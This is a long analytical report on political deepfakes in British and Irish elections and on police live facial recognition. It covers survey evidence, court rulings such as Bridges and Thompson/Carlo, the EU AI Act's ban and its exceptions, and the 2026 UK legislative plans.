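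Deepfakes in local races are also easy to miss. Thousands of candidates stood in Britain in May 2026. Full Fact's software monitored the social media claims of over a thousand, and the charity relied on readers to send in what they had seen locally. A fake about a council candidate might reach only a few hundred people and never be noticed by a journalist, yet a few dozen votes can decide a council seat.

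Counts of deceptive content also often leave out the harassment of women. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told PoliticsHome about a sexually explicit deepfake of an anti-corruption activist in Montenegro, which some politicians used to discredit the activist. Removing deepfakes would still leave much of the abuse in place, however. In Ireland, the most notorious sexual mockery of Humphreys was a video of a male commentator impersonating her, which required no AI.

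The loss of trust is the hardest of these harms to check. In October 2025, a deepfake showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to Reform UK. He fears that voters who cannot tell real posts from fake ones will "switch off, and turnout will collapse". Turnout in Ireland's presidential election that month was 45.8%, up 1.9 percentage points on 2018, despite the fake bulletin and the claims of rigging. One election can't refute a prediction of slow decline, but this one doesn't support it. Unexpectedly, many of Freeman's constituents told him that the episode had made them value an MP they could meet in person.

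These gaps in the record justify better monitoring, especially of local races and the abuse of candidates, but they are not evidence that unrecorded deepfakes are numerous or effective. Recorded deepfakes have repeatedly confused some voters and wronged the people they depict, and no documented case shows that one changed a national result.

### Why a close result is hard to explain

Suppose 3 million people vote, 3% of them see a deepfake of a candidate, and one in ten of those viewers switches from that candidate to the main rival. The candidate loses 9,000 votes and the rival gains them, which moves the margin by 18,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points, enough to decide a very close election. Polls taken before and after the deepfake appeared would almost certainly miss the change, because it lowers the candidate's share by only 0.3 points, and an ordinary poll of 2,000 people has a margin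 of error of about two points on each candidate's share.

Asking viewers how they voted doesn't reliably measure the fake's effect. People who followed Harabin on Telegram were probably unlikely to vote for Šimečka anyway, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate it. View counts are a poor substitute because, as a witness told MPs in a UK Parliament transcript, people often watch outrageous content without believing it. Other news also breaks in the last days of a campaign, and when a fake appears two days before the vote, there is little time to separate their effects.

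The New Hampshire calls might have allowed a better test. American states record who voted, so a researcher with the list of numbers dialled could compare turnout among people who received the call with turnout among similar people who did not. But the comparison would be fair only if Kramer had not chosen people who were already more or less likely to vote.

Investigators can more easily rule out that a deepfake affected the result when the winning margin is much larger than the deepfake's audience, as it was in Ireland. In a close race, they would need to know how many people saw or heard it, and they may never find out if it spread through chain emails, private messages or phone calls.

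## Surveys of public support, fear and trust

Scottish legislators said in 2020 that live facial recognition would break with policing by consent, but they had not established what the public thought. The best evidence since then is the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), which surveyed 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales online from 6 to 24 January 2025. The researchers invited a random sample of a large panel, and 40% took part. The margin of error for the whole sample is about two percentage points.

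In a survey, 64% of people supported police use of facial recognition, though only 14% supported it strongly. Another 11% opposed it, and about a quarter took neither side. The question covered every type of facial recognition, and people liked the retrospective kind best. Some 81% thought it always or usually acceptable for the police to search a database for a suspect's face after a crime, compared with 59% for scanning a crowd for suspects.

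The Home Office also reports that 88% found scanning crowds acceptable, but this includes the 29% who called it only "sometimes" acceptable. Someone who would allow the cameras only after a terrorist attack could have given that answer, so 59% is a fairer measure of support for ordinary deployments. Even that support may not be firm, because only a quarter of the sample had heard more than a little about police use of the technology. Many people were therefore reacting mainly to the survey's short description, in which an officer checks each match before approaching anyone.

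The Home Office wants the police to use facial recognition more, so its survey is worth checking against others. POST, Parliament's science research office, reports that King's College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner all found similar levels of support. *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* (2026), Ipsos' poll of 970 adults in England and Wales on 5 February 2026, also found the public in favour.

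Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), a survey of 4,109 British adults, about 70% supported police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations. In a 2025 survey by the same institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 91% thought the technology was beneficial for policing. These figures do not show a change in support, because people can see a benefit in something and still oppose it.

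### The survey, the dialogue and the consultation

The Home Office's consultation on a new law was open to anyone and closed on 12 February 2026. The civil liberties group Liberty explained how to respond and "very strongly" urged anyone with a view to do so. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, also responded. Such campaigning is legitimate, but it means the replies came disproportionately from people and organisations with strong opinions.

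A large enough difference in motivation to reply can reverse the result. If opponents had been six times as likely to reply as supporters, the 11% of the public who oppose facial recognition would have sent slightly more replies than the 64% who support it. The number of replies therefore can't show what share of the public holds a view. The replies can still show what the arguments are, and a single reply from an expert may identify a flaw in the proposed law that thousands of survey respondents would miss.

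The Home Office also planned to approach under-represented groups separately, because some people might not answer an ordinary consultation. It did so partly through a public dialogue, in which a small group of recruits is given time to learn about a subject and discuss it. Science and Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication* describes an earlier dialogue on AI in policing, in which 58 people attended workshops and heard from specialists. Participants can explain what worries them and what would change their minds, which a tick-box survey rarely captures. But there are too few of them to represent the country, and after several hours with experts they know far more about the subject than most voters.

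For the Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026), 36 Londoners discussed the Metropolitan Police in three groups in June 2026. Most supported greater use of technology, but only if it seemed effective, proportionate and accountable, according to the think tank's summary, *What Londoners think about crime, technology and the police* (2026). These conditions are more informative than the majority support, which could easily have gone the other way with different participants in such a small sample.

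The Home Office's response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), concluded that the whole process had shown public support for a specific law. That may well be true, since so many people attach conditions to their approval of facial recognition. But the published survey results cover when people find the technology acceptable, not whether Parliament should pass a new law, and neither the consultation nor the dialogue could measure national opinion. The Home Office had better evidence for its statement that people wanted stronger safeguards, because a consultation is a good way to find out which safeguards they want.

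### Murderers, shoplifters and protesters

Support depends heavily on whom the police are looking for. In the Home Office survey, people were most willing to accept live facial recognition for murder, terrorism and sexual violence. Fewer accepted it for antisocial behaviour and fraud, though still more than half. Even among the 306 people who had said the police should never scan crowds for suspects, 54% accepted it for murder when asked about particular crimes.

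Ministers tend to defend live facial recognition by citing rapists and other violent offenders, the cases where public support is strongest. In London, however, theft and related offences were the most common reason for arrest in 2025, according to Zoë Garbett's count. People who support using the technology to find violent offenders do not necessarily support using it to find shoplifters.

The place matters too. The table shows how many people considered live facial recognition acceptable in some of the locations that the survey listed.

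| Location | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
| Riots | 79% |
| Train and bus stations | 70% |
| Protests or public demonstrations | 64% |
| Shopping centres and high streets | 61% |
| Festivals and carnivals | 55% |
| Schools | 38% |
| Around places of worship | 38% |
| Residential streets | 37% |

The survey found that 64% of the public would accept the cameras at protests to search for people suspected of crimes. This should trouble campaigners, but the figure does not measure support for letting the police identify the demonstrators themselves.

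Support also depended on how much crime an area had. When asked about using live facial recognition in places with a lot of crime, 79% of people thought it always or usually acceptable, compared with 36% for places with little crime.

### Who supports it less

White respondents were significantly more likely than others to support police use of facial recognition, and Black respondents were significantly more likely to oppose it. Asian respondents were more likely to say that scanning crowds for suspects is never acceptable. Black respondents were also more likely to have heard a fair amount about how the police use the technology, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain their opposition.

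The Home Office warns that factors other than ethnicity may explain these differences. For example, younger people were more likely to object, and Britain's ethnic minorities are younger on average than its White population. The survey included only 207 Black people, so any percentage for them has a margin of error of at least seven points. The survey is still good evidence that consent is uneven. Majority support nationally can't show that residents of Newham, a diverse London borough whose council voted against the cameras, agree to being scanned.

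Support varied more with trust in the police, from 81% among people who trusted them completely to 30% among those who didn't trust them at all. It is unclear whether distrust causes opposition, but if it does, better software will do little to reduce that opposition. In a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, reported by Policing Insight, almost 80% were comfortable with the police using facial recognition to look for people on watchlists, but only around 55% trusted the police to use the technology. So at least roughly a quarter were comfortable with this use but didn't trust the police with the technology.

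Supporters can also be worried. Polling described in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) found that most Londoners have concerns about errors, racial bias, privacy or surveillance. This is consistent with the national survey, in which about nine in ten people picked at least one concern from a list. Misuse or hacking worried 68% of them and false identification worried 49%, but only 20% chose bias, the problem that laboratories and parliamentary committees have focused on most.

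More than three in five Britons fear being wrongly implicated by facial recognition, according to an Opinium poll covered in GB News' *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (2026). The fear is out of proportion to the risk in any single scan, given the Metropolitan Police's recorded rate of false alerts, but people may reasonably worry about a rare mistake if they doubt they could quickly clear it up.

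### Would people stay away?

The Home Office survey included a question relevant to the chilling effect, about going to a public area where respondents knew the police were using live facial recognition. Most (67%) said it would not affect whether they went there, and 8% would be more willing to go. Another 17% would consider avoiding the area or spending less time in it, and 4% would avoid it completely. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to give one of these last two answers.

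One person in five is a lot, but these are stated intentions, and people who tell a pollster they would take another route may not do it. The question also didn't mention protests. Protesters have more reason than shoppers to fear being identified, so the answers might understate the effect on political activity and overstate the effect on shopping. Police forces could easily check the effect on shopping by comparing the number of pedestrians on days with and without cameras.

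Studies of protest need a more careful design that separates intention from attendance. For *Free-Riding for Future* (2021), a study of climate protest, researchers asked people whether they intended to join a Fridays for Future rally on 20 September 2019, then asked the same people afterwards whether they had gone. The study did not cover surveillance, but researchers could test its effect in a similar study by telling a random half of the participants, truthfully, that the police would be scanning faces.

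In the closest study to such an experiment, Festic, Buchi and colleagues showed 827 people accounts of online data surveillance at 19 points over six weeks. Participants became less comfortable with sharing opinions and looking for information. But those who had seen more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable than those who had seen fewer, so the effect did not clearly build up. The researchers measured comfort, which is closer to intention than to behaviour.

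### People who have been watched

Interviews provide more convincing detail. For *How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?*, Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) studied Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that blocked a main road in The Hague in 2023, by observing protests and conducting 41 interviews with activists and police. Some activists had deleted social media posts or closed their accounts. One was too afraid of another night in a cell to take a leading role again, and another found it harder to recruit friends.

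These people reported changing their behaviour, which is stronger evidence than answers to a hypothetical question. But much of their fear followed the arrest of eight activists for sedition over online posts. The activists also suspected, and feared, that drones and body cameras were recognising their faces, although the Dutch police did not use AI at the blockades. Storbeck and colleagues therefore want the police to publish which tools they use, why, and on what legal basis. This could ease exaggerated fears, but it might also confirm others.

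The movement did not collapse either. Police arrested 1,579 people at a blockade in May 2023 and 2,400 in one day that September. Some activists responded to surveillance by being extremely open rather than cautious. The police changed too. Officers wore balaclavas to protect their own privacy, which risked making them look more threatening to the protesters.

Such interviews tend to miss people whom surveillance keeps away, because researchers find protesters by going to protests. *Information Security in Small-Scale Protests* (2026), a study of opposition to an oil pipeline in Uganda, is based on interviews with 13 people, 11 of whom had been arrested or detained for protesting. They know what it is like to be watched by a hostile state, but surveillance did not deter them. ASIS International, a security industry association, quoted a Brooklyn imam who had heard from worshippers that they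 would pray at home because of a police camera outside the mosque. This account is second-hand and concerns a camera rather than facial recognition, but it describes people giving up a lawful gathering.

### Observed behaviour

The largest study of what people actually did, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. This is serious evidence that facial recognition can help a state suppress protest, but it can't show how much of the reduction came from people staying at home out of fear and how much from police catching organisers or arriving sooner. Protesters in China also face much harsher consequences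 than those in Britain.

In democracies, the best evidence of what people actually do under surveillance, rather than what they predict they would do, is again about the internet. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* describes research on how people used Wikipedia after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013. The research found clear evidence of a chilling effect, which may have reached tens of millions of people. The size of the effect may not carry over to protests, because it is easier to skip an encyclopedia article than to abandon a march that your friends are attending.

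Researchers can now study the question directly in London. Police used live facial recognition at an anti-immigration protest there on 16 May 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). Six months earlier, Mark Rowley had told the London Assembly that the Metropolitan Police had not used it at a protest. Two days before the protest, Big Brother Watch (2026) predicted that the cameras would "put many people off expressing their views". Crowd size can't show whether they did, because nobody knows how many people would have come without the cameras. Researchers would need to survey likely protesters before and after several marches, some with cameras and some without.

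### Worry about deepfakes

Polls about exposure to deepfakes are hard to interpret because people often don't know whether they have seen one. In Opinium's poll of May 2026, about 30% of British voters said they had seen AI-made content about a politician. The poll would have produced the same figure if only 10% had really seen such content and 22% of the rest had mistaken ordinary footage for AI. It could also have missed some real exposure, since a voter completely fooled by a fake would not report having seen one.

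Worry is an even weaker guide to exposure, because a news story, a politician's speech or a committee's warning can make people worry about deepfakes they have never come across. They may also be thinking about how bad a successful forgery would be rather than how likely it is. A poll in which most voters fear deepfakes is good evidence that they would welcome protection, but it can't show that deepfakes are common or that anyone's vote has changed.

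In experiments, viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, so a poll showing that voters felt able to recognise fakes would be weak evidence that they could.

Trust in institutions can also fall for other reasons while deepfakes are spreading. In Slovakia, most people distrusted the government before the fake recording of Michal Šimečka appeared, so the recording can't have caused that distrust. People who already distrust institutions may also seek out hostile videos. A one-time survey would then find that viewers of deepfakes were less trusting even if the deepfakes had no effect.

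To separate the two, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, starting before they saw any deepfakes, and record what appeared on their screens instead of relying on memory. They would then compare changes in trust among people who had started with similar views. The follow-ups in Michael Hameleers's and Marquart's experiments lasted only days, too short to detect a gradual loss of faith in courts, parliaments or election results. Without longer studies, the claim that deepfakes have already reduced trust in institutions is a plausible guess.

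## Court rulings and new laws on public face-scanning

Most people in England and Wales support police use of facial recognition, but whether it is lawful depends mainly on the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply under the Human Rights Act 1998. Article 8 protects private life, Article 10 free expression and Article 11 peaceful assembly.

Judges first ask whether the police interfered with one of these rights. If so, they ask whether the police acted in accordance with the law and, if they did, whether the interference was proportionate. The police lose if they fail either of the last two tests.

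The second question covers more than whether the police have a legal power. Holgate and Farbey explain that the rules must also be public, and clear enough to stop officers from acting on a whim. But the rules need not be in an Act of Parliament, so a police force's own policy can be enough.

Two cases about stop and search show the difference clear rules can make. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British counter-terrorism power because officers could search people on a hunch. In 2015 Britain's Supreme Court upheld a power to search for knives and other weapons. That power required police to have evidence for believing the searches were necessary, to search only in a defined area for a limited time, and to keep written records.

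### The South Wales case

Ed Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020, remains the leading British case. The lower court had found that live facial recognition interferes with private life even if the police delete a passer-by's data almost at once. An ordinary street photograph does not interfere in this way, but face-scanning software extracts data unique to the person and compares it with a watchlist.

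The lower court also found that the police did not need a new statute, because their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime allows them to make reasonable use of photographs. They do need specific statutory powers for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints. The law therefore treats face-scanning differently from fingerprinting everyone at a station, though Silkie Carlo's comparison between the two may work as a moral argument. The Court of Appeal put live facial recognition somewhere between keeping photographs and keeping fingerprints or DNA.

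South Wales Police lost because their rules left too much to individual officers. The force could add suspects to a watchlist, but also "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. It had no criteria for where to put the cameras. The judges also found that the force had not properly assessed the risks to people's data, and had breached its equality duty by failing to check adequately whether the software was biased by race or sex. Because of the equality finding, a force can't rely only on a manufacturer's assurances about bias.

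Bridges lost on proportionality, however. The judges considered the effect on him negligible, since the police had neither stopped him nor kept his data, and they held that scanning many other people did not make that effect weightier. They therefore gave almost no weight to the scale of the scanning, which is campaigners' strongest objection. Their reasoning is sound if the only harm is a momentary scan of each person, but less convincing if widespread scanning discourages people from protesting, because that harm depends on how common the cameras are.

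### The protester in the Moscow metro

In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Nikolai Glukhin, whom Moscow police had identified and arrested after his solo protest in the metro. The judges strongly doubted that Russian law set clear enough limits on facial recognition, but they did not need to decide that point because they found that using such an intrusive technology to find and arrest him was not necessary in a democratic society. Glukhin had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, and his offence was minor. The court also found a breach of his freedom of expression.

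*Glukhin* and *Bridges* are compatible because the police took no action against Bridges when he walked past a camera, while the search for Glukhin led to his arrest for peaceful dissent. A British court would face a harder case if officers scanned a march for wanted suspects and also found people wanted for minor protest offences. The Metropolitan Police's policy for major events allows a watchlist to include anyone wanted by the courts, even if the original offence was minor. A demonstrator who had missed a court date over a previous protest could therefore be on it.

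### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, Metropolitan Police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson with a watchlist photograph of his brother. Thompson is a Black community worker who tries to keep young people away from violence. His brother was on bail, accused of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right man, but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

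The human check partly worked, since the officers suspected a mistake, but Thompson was still stopped. His experience supports the human rights committee's point that having a person involved is not enough, because the outcome depends on what officers do with their doubts.

Thompson and Carlo went to court in May 2024. By then the force had decided, three weeks after the stop, to review its policy. It accepted that parts of the old policy were unclear and might make it seem more permissive than intended, and it published a new one on 11 September 2024. That December the parties agreed to settle the claim about the old policy, with the force paying Thompson, so no court ruled on the policy that applied when officers stopped him.

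### Why the Metropolitan Police won

In their remaining claim, Thompson and Carlo argued only that the force's new policy on live facial recognition gave officers so much discretion that nobody could foresee how they would use it. They accepted that the force had the power to use the technology and that the policy was public and comprehensible. They did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate, perhaps because Bridges had lost on that point.

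Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They found that the new policy answered the two questions South Wales Police had left open, who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. It permits live facial recognition in three situations:

- at hotspots for crime or missing people;
- to protect important infrastructure, or public events where intelligence points to a threat to safety;
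- at a place where specific intelligence indicates that a wanted person is likely to be.

The watchlist must fit the reason for the deployment. At a crime hotspot, for example, the police may look for local suspects in the kinds of crime common there, and for anyone suspected of serious crime or wanted by the courts. A senior officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate.

The force identifies crime hotspots by dividing London into hexagons 400 metres across. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days with crimes, and takes account of neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area.

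The claimants objected that officers could also rely on "operational experience" to identify a hotspot. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges took this to mean the force's accumulated experience, used alongside crime data and intelligence, rather than one officer's instinct. They also rejected the claim that the police could in effect choose any crowded place, because some quiet areas qualify as hotspots and many busy ones do not.

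That answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but the policy still covers a large area. About 15,000 such hexagons would cover London, so nearly 4,000 would qualify on their crime rate alone, and more could qualify because of rising crime. Because the test is relative, even the safest command area always has hotspots. The police still have to justify each deployment, and they have far too few cameras to cover all these places at once.

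The claimants had tried to make a similar point with reports by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research. The judges refused to admit the reports because they dealt with how much of London the cameras could cover, rather than whether the policy was lawful. The refusal follows from how narrow the claim was. A rule allowing the police to scan every street in London every Tuesday would be predictable, but it could be challenged as disproportionate.

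Holgate and Farbey also excluded or gave no weight to much of Carlo's evidence, because she had acted as an advocate and offered opinions rather than facts. Parliamentary committees have no such rules of evidence, so the human rights committee heard similar opinions from her without having to decide which counted as proof.

### What the judgment leaves open

Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow challenge left questions unanswered. The most important is whether scanning millions of people to make about a thousand arrests a year is proportionate. The judges did not have to decide that, or whether the force had met its equality duty. They also refused to speculate about permanent cameras like those in Croydon, or about adding facial recognition to ordinary CCTV networks, although both could make scanning much more common.

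The judgment covers only one force's policy for overt use of facial recognition, not other forces' rules or covert use. But it weakens the claim that British police have no legal basis at all for live facial recognition. When Baroness Hamwee asked in 2024 whether live facial recognition was legal, the Metropolitan Police were still using the old policy.

The judges accepted that using the cameras at protests could affect freedom of expression and assembly. They relied on a safeguard that requires officers to consider any chilling effect before approving a deployment. The force therefore assesses its own plans, and the judgment did not examine how well officers had done so at any particular march. Less than four weeks after the judgment, the police used live facial recognition at a protest in London.

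Both claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. By the end of April, Big Brother Watch was asking supporters to help pay for the appeal (*Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026).

### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act sets much tighter limits on the police. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned them from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions:

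- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying suspects in 16 categories of crime, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

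A judge or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start scanning first, but must ask for authorisation within 24 hours. If they don't get it, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. The police must also assess the effect on people's rights and limit the time, place and people covered. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

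The exceptions apply only where a country has passed a law to use them, and that law may be stricter than the EU's. The German state of Hesse, for instance, changed its police law and in 2025 began using live facial recognition around Frankfurt's main station for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorism. Ireland has a treaty opt-out from parts of EU police law, so the ban does not fully bind its police. This makes the limits in Ireland's own legislation more important, and its draft bill dealt with searching recorded footage rather than scanning crowds live.

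Much of the Metropolitan Police's face-scanning would not fit the EU exceptions. Ordinary theft, which accounts for many of the arrests in London, is not on the list of crimes. The police also could not scan a crowd just to check whether registered sex offenders were keeping to their conditions. They could still look for a murder or rape suspect if a judge agreed.

The AI Act's ban on live face-scanning does not cover shops, which must follow data protection law instead, or searches of recorded footage. Scanning marchers live to identify them under Hungary's law on banned marches would not seem to fit any of the ban's exceptions, but searching the footage afterwards would fall outside the ban. The Act classes retrospective police searches as high-risk and has separate rules for them. The main change under debate in 2026 was a delay to the high-risk rules, from August 2026 to December 2027.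 The delay would not affect the ban on live scanning, but people would wait longer for protection from misuse of recorded footage.

Some American cities have chosen simpler bans. San Francisco stopped its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, and Portland, Oregon, later extended its ban to private businesses in places open to the public. But legislators can reverse such bans. Virginia largely stopped local police from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again under conditions the following year. New Orleans also relaxed its ban in 2022, and its police then broke the looser rules by receiving live alerts.

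### The British plan of November 2026

By early 2026 there was unusually broad agreement in Britain that the law was inadequate. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation accepted in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that the law gave neither the police nor the public enough confidence. Big Brother Watch complained in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread through police forces and businesses without specific legislation. The case for a statute remained after the High Court's ruling that April, because the police write their own policy and can change it, even when it is clear enough to be lawful.

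On 4 November the Home Office promised a specific law for England and Wales. It would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and allow it only where officers believed wanted people "could be present". This could be looser than part of the Metropolitan Police's existing policy, which requires the wanted person to be "likely" to be there when a deployment is based on specific intelligence. Bridges's lawyers had asked the courts to require a reasonable suspicion or real probability that wanted people might be present, but the judges did not consider that necessary.

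Sarah Jones, the policing minister, said she would not expect the police to use the technology to find someone with an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. It is harder to decide whether they should use it for crimes such as shoplifting. The EU settled that question with a list of offences, but the Home Office's announcement did not include one.

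A new independent body would replace and expand existing oversight roles, check whether police forces were following the rules and advise ministers on new technologies. In extreme cases, it could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. That is a stronger power than publishing a critical report, but an injunction would follow a failure to comply, whereas in the European system a judge considers each use before it begins.

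The technology would also have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. Given the laboratory results, passing them would not be enough unless the law also controlled the match threshold. The Home Office said its new software for retrospective searches had passed such tests and would be available to forces in 2027.

The police would have one legal code, and businesses that use facial recognition against crime would have another. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page wanted the same standards for both. The business code could still match the police code, but it could also set lower standards for shops.

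The proposals reach beyond the police. The campaign group JUSTICE (2026) had asked for the law to cover every public body involved in law enforcement, including councils, the tax authority and the benefits department. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises to include "other public bodies", and EconoTimes reports that the framework would also cover some work to protect vulnerable people. This would bring more users under the rules, but it could also give more of them explicit permission to scan faces, because the framework would grant powers as well as impose duties.

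### The details still missing

William Webster, the biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, supported the plan but thought it lacked detail. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, asked seven questions:

- Which safeguards will be in the Act, and which in the code?
- How will the law measure necessity and proportionality?
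- Who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable?
- What will meaningful oversight involve in practice?
- How will national technical and operational standards emerge?
- Who will make businesses comply, and how?
- Will the new body have enough resources?

The most important question may be whether Parliament puts the main limits in the Act or in a code. If they are in the Act, a later government will need another Act to remove them. Limits in a code are usually easier to change, which is useful when technology moves quickly but gives the public less protection from a government that wants more surveillance. Webster had also seen forces run their deployments differently, and the code could help make them more consistent.

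Scotland already has an independent biometrics commissioner with a statutory code. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* explains that the Scottish Parliament nominates and funds the commissioner, who reports only to Parliament and can hear complaints from the public. The Home Office could copy this arrangement for the new body in England and Wales. Otherwise, that body would oversee police forces on behalf of the department that funds their facial recognition vans.

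The government had promised a dedicated framework in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, and intends to create it through the Police Reform Bill. Ministers had not yet put that bill before Parliament when Webster published his questions. The police code will probably take longer, since the government plans to write it in consultation with a regulator that does not yet exist. Meanwhile, the government has spent £11 million to triple the number of face-scanning vans.

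The Home Affairs Committee has also opened an inquiry, announced on 25 November, into whether new police technologies, including live facial recognition, are delivering the benefits the government expects (*New inquiry*, 2026). The Croydon pilot lacked a comparison with similar areas, which the committee could ask for before Parliament finishes with the bill.

### What committees asked for and what they got

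The government rejected the committees' recommendations for years, according to Biometric Update's *UK government rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium* and *UK government rejects Lords police inquiry's biometrics tech recommendations*. The committees were not solely responsible for the later change of policy, as Computer Weekly notes that two former biometrics commissioners and an independent legal review had also called for regulation.

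| What the committee wanted | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A halt until Parliament passed a law (House of Commons, 2019) | Refused; a law is planned, but police use has grown |
| Proof of a legal basis before Police Scotland used it (Scottish Parliament, 2020) | Scotland has a statutory biometrics code and an independent commissioner |
| An assessment of a possible moratorium (European Parliament, 2021) | EU ban on live police use, with exceptions |
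| A national body to regulate police technology (House of Lords, 2022) | Planned for biometric and similar technologies |
| A register of algorithms and a duty of candour (House of Lords, 2022) | Neither was in the November announcement |
| Immediate legislation on live facial recognition (House of Lords, 2024) | Promised, but not before Parliament on 17 November |
| An answer on whether expansion should wait for the law (human rights committee, March 2026) | Expansion has gone ahead |
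| An answer on rules for shops and other private users (human rights committee, March 2026) | A separate legal code is planned |
| Approval before anyone uses high-risk AI (human rights committee, September 2026) | No equivalent in the November announcement |

Ministers have acted most on the requests for rules and oversight, which police leaders can also support. Al Murray, director of PoliceAI, a policing technology body, welcomed the framework because it would help forces adopt the technology consistently and with public confidence. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, called live facial recognition a "massive step forward" and compared it with fingerprints and DNA. He also thought the consultation was necessary and wanted a police officer to make the final decision on each match.

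The Register's *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London* quotes a statement from the police side urging ministers to enable the technology "rather than over-regulate" it. The concern about over-regulation is reasonable if slow approval would let a dangerous person escape. The EU's emergency procedure addresses that risk by letting officers start scanning before a judge has decided.

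Campaigners disagree about whether regulation is enough. Liberty welcomed the promise of a dedicated law but said safeguards should have been in place before the cameras were used on high streets. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argues that facial recognition is inherently disproportionate and calls for broad bans covering public and private users. British judges have not accepted that view. They found the intrusion on Bridges negligible, and Thompson and Carlo did not ask them to reconsider.

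If Parliament allows any exceptions, Statewatch wants them limited to law enforcement, with an independent body able to approve or refuse each use. This fallback is fairly close to the EU rule. Reviewing each use would not overwhelm such a body, since London had 231 deployments in 2025, or between four and five a week. The police would find it much harder to accept a European-style list of offences, which would rule out many of the arrests they now make.

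## Laws and technical measures against political deepfakes

Deepfakes are harder to regulate than police cameras because Parliament can't just give instructions to a few dozen police forces. Anyone with a laptop can make a deepfake, often under a false name and sometimes from another country. Legislators have therefore tried to regulate several groups, including forgers, the companies that make the generators and the websites that show the results. Engineers have tried to make recordings easier to check.

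### What British election law covers

Britain has no specific law against political deepfakes, but older offences cover some of them. Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election result. According to Full Fact's *Second reading briefing*, it is unclear whether a deepfake would count as a false statement.

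The same section prohibits falsely announcing that a candidate has withdrawn, if the aim is to help another candidate. A British video like the Irish one about Catherine Connolly might therefore already be illegal. The offence of undue influence covers attempts to deceive people about how an election is run, such as a claim that the vote has been cancelled.

The larger gap concerns deepfakes that falsely show someone taking a political position. When George Freeman reported the video of his supposed defection to Reform UK, the police told him it did not meet the test for a crime. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, explains that the Online Safety Act would probably cover only sexual deepfakes of politicians. A politician could sue for defamation over other kinds, but that is expensive, and the person responsible is often anonymous. Nobody seems to have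 been prosecuted for malicious communications over a political deepfake.

Ministers had an opportunity to close the gap with the Representation of the People Bill, which reached the House of Lords in September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). Full Fact (2026) told MPs that the bill goes some way towards strengthening the Electoral Commission's enforcement powers. It also extends the rules on digital imprints, the notices that identify who is behind online campaign material. When MPs first debated the bill in March, it contained nothing specific about deepfakes.

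In a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill*, the MP Zöe Franklin asked for section 106 to criminalise the use of deepfakes to smear candidates. The Electoral Commission had called for the same change, as had the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs, including Franklin, that had examined the security of candidates and elections. Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, proposed two new clauses for the bill, which a colleague called "excellent" at a hearing reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses*. Before the bill appeared, PoliticsHome had expected such amendments to focus narrowly on the impersonation of candidates.

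On 30 November 2026, several peers called for a ban on AI-made fake video and audio of politicians. Mortimer reports that the government refused because there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online.

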